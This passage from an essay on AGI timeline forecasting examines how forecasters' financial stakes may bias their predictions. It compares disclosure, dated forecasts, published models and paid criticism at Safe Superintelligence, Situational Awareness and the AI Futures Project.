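In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja asks whether the "drop-in remote AI workers" in Aschenbrenner's essay will exist by the end of 2027. This is closer to Aschenbrenner's forecast than either Metaculus question. However, Khoja would also count a system that a lab used only internally, which outsiders might not hear about.

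Lab employees would be the best-informed people to bet on such questions. In *When Will We Reach AGI*, Drew reports that companies are rushing to stop staff from using confidential information on prediction markets. That protects the companies' secrets but also keeps some of the most useful information out of the odds.

### Safeguards for people who already have a stake

A founder can't easily give up his stake, but he can make its effect on his forecasts easier to notice. Disclosing the stake is the obvious first step, though experiments suggest that readers don't know how much to discount a conflicted adviser's advice, so they also need a way to check the forecast.

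A fund manager could publish a dated probability before he trades on it, and again before he changes his position. Readers would then know the investment hadn't caused the forecast. If he didn't want to reveal a profitable idea, he could first publish only a cryptographic hash of the forecast, a short code calculated from its text. When he later released the forecast, anyone could recalculate the code to confirm that he hadn't changed the text.

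| Safeguard | Safe Superintelligence | Situational Awareness | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing holdings | Sutskever's OpenAI stake came out in court | Quarterly filings, with large gaps | Some outside roles, no public list of staff investments |
| Dating forecasts before trades | A range of dates in an interview | The 2024 essay | Regular dated forecasts, no fund to trade |
| Publishing a model | No | Trend estimates in the essay | Yes |
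| Separating forecasts from fundraising | No | No | No |
| Inviting criticism | No public scheme | No public scheme | Payments, bets and outside reviewers |

The table covers only what public documents show. Any of the three may do more in private.

Aschenbrenner published his essay before his fund took any money, so it meets the requirement that a forecast come before the investment. His forecast of superintelligence in 2028 doesn't, because he sent it to investors when Anthropic was already the fund's largest position. The law requires his quarterly filings, so they aren't evidence that he is unusually open.

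The AI Futures Project does much more than the other two. Readers can change the assumptions in its model online, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that each author chose how much weight to give its three methods. Readers who think Kokotajlo is biased can therefore enter their own numbers and see how far the date moves. In January 2026 the project also invited the public to forecast that year's benchmark scores and revenues, which will let people compare its staff's forecasts with everyone else's.

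AI Futures Project also pays critics. On its *About Us* page, it offers $100 for finding an error in *AI 2027*, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. The team says it would "love to find a bet" with people who disagree. Hundreds of people, including Marcus, reviewed the scenario before publication, and FutureSearch supplied independent forecasts. The payments are small for the work involved, and the team decides who has earned the $250, so an outside judge would make that offer more convincing.

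The same page discloses that the project's chief operating officer, Jonas Vollmer, helps manage Macroscopic Ventures, an AI venture fund and philanthropic foundation. The page doesn't list the fund's investments, so readers can't tell whether earlier AGI would make them more valuable.

None of the three keeps forecasting separate from fundraising. On its donor page, the AI Futures Project presents *AI 2027* as the example of its work and tells donors that "Funding us is a bet on our team". To its credit, it also told donors it might write an ending with longer timelines, to make clear that it wasn't confident of AGI by 2027 or soon after, though it gave itself only a 25–50% chance of making this a priority. Donors could help by committing several years of funding in advance, so that the team could move its dates by a decade without worrying about next year's salaries.

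This separation would be hardest at Safe Superintelligence, because Sutskever runs the research, raises the money and is the only person there who has publicly given a range of dates. He could still publish a few milestones he expects his research to reach by 2028, with a probability for each, and let someone outside the company score them. This would give his investors a record to judge him by without necessarily revealing how the research works.
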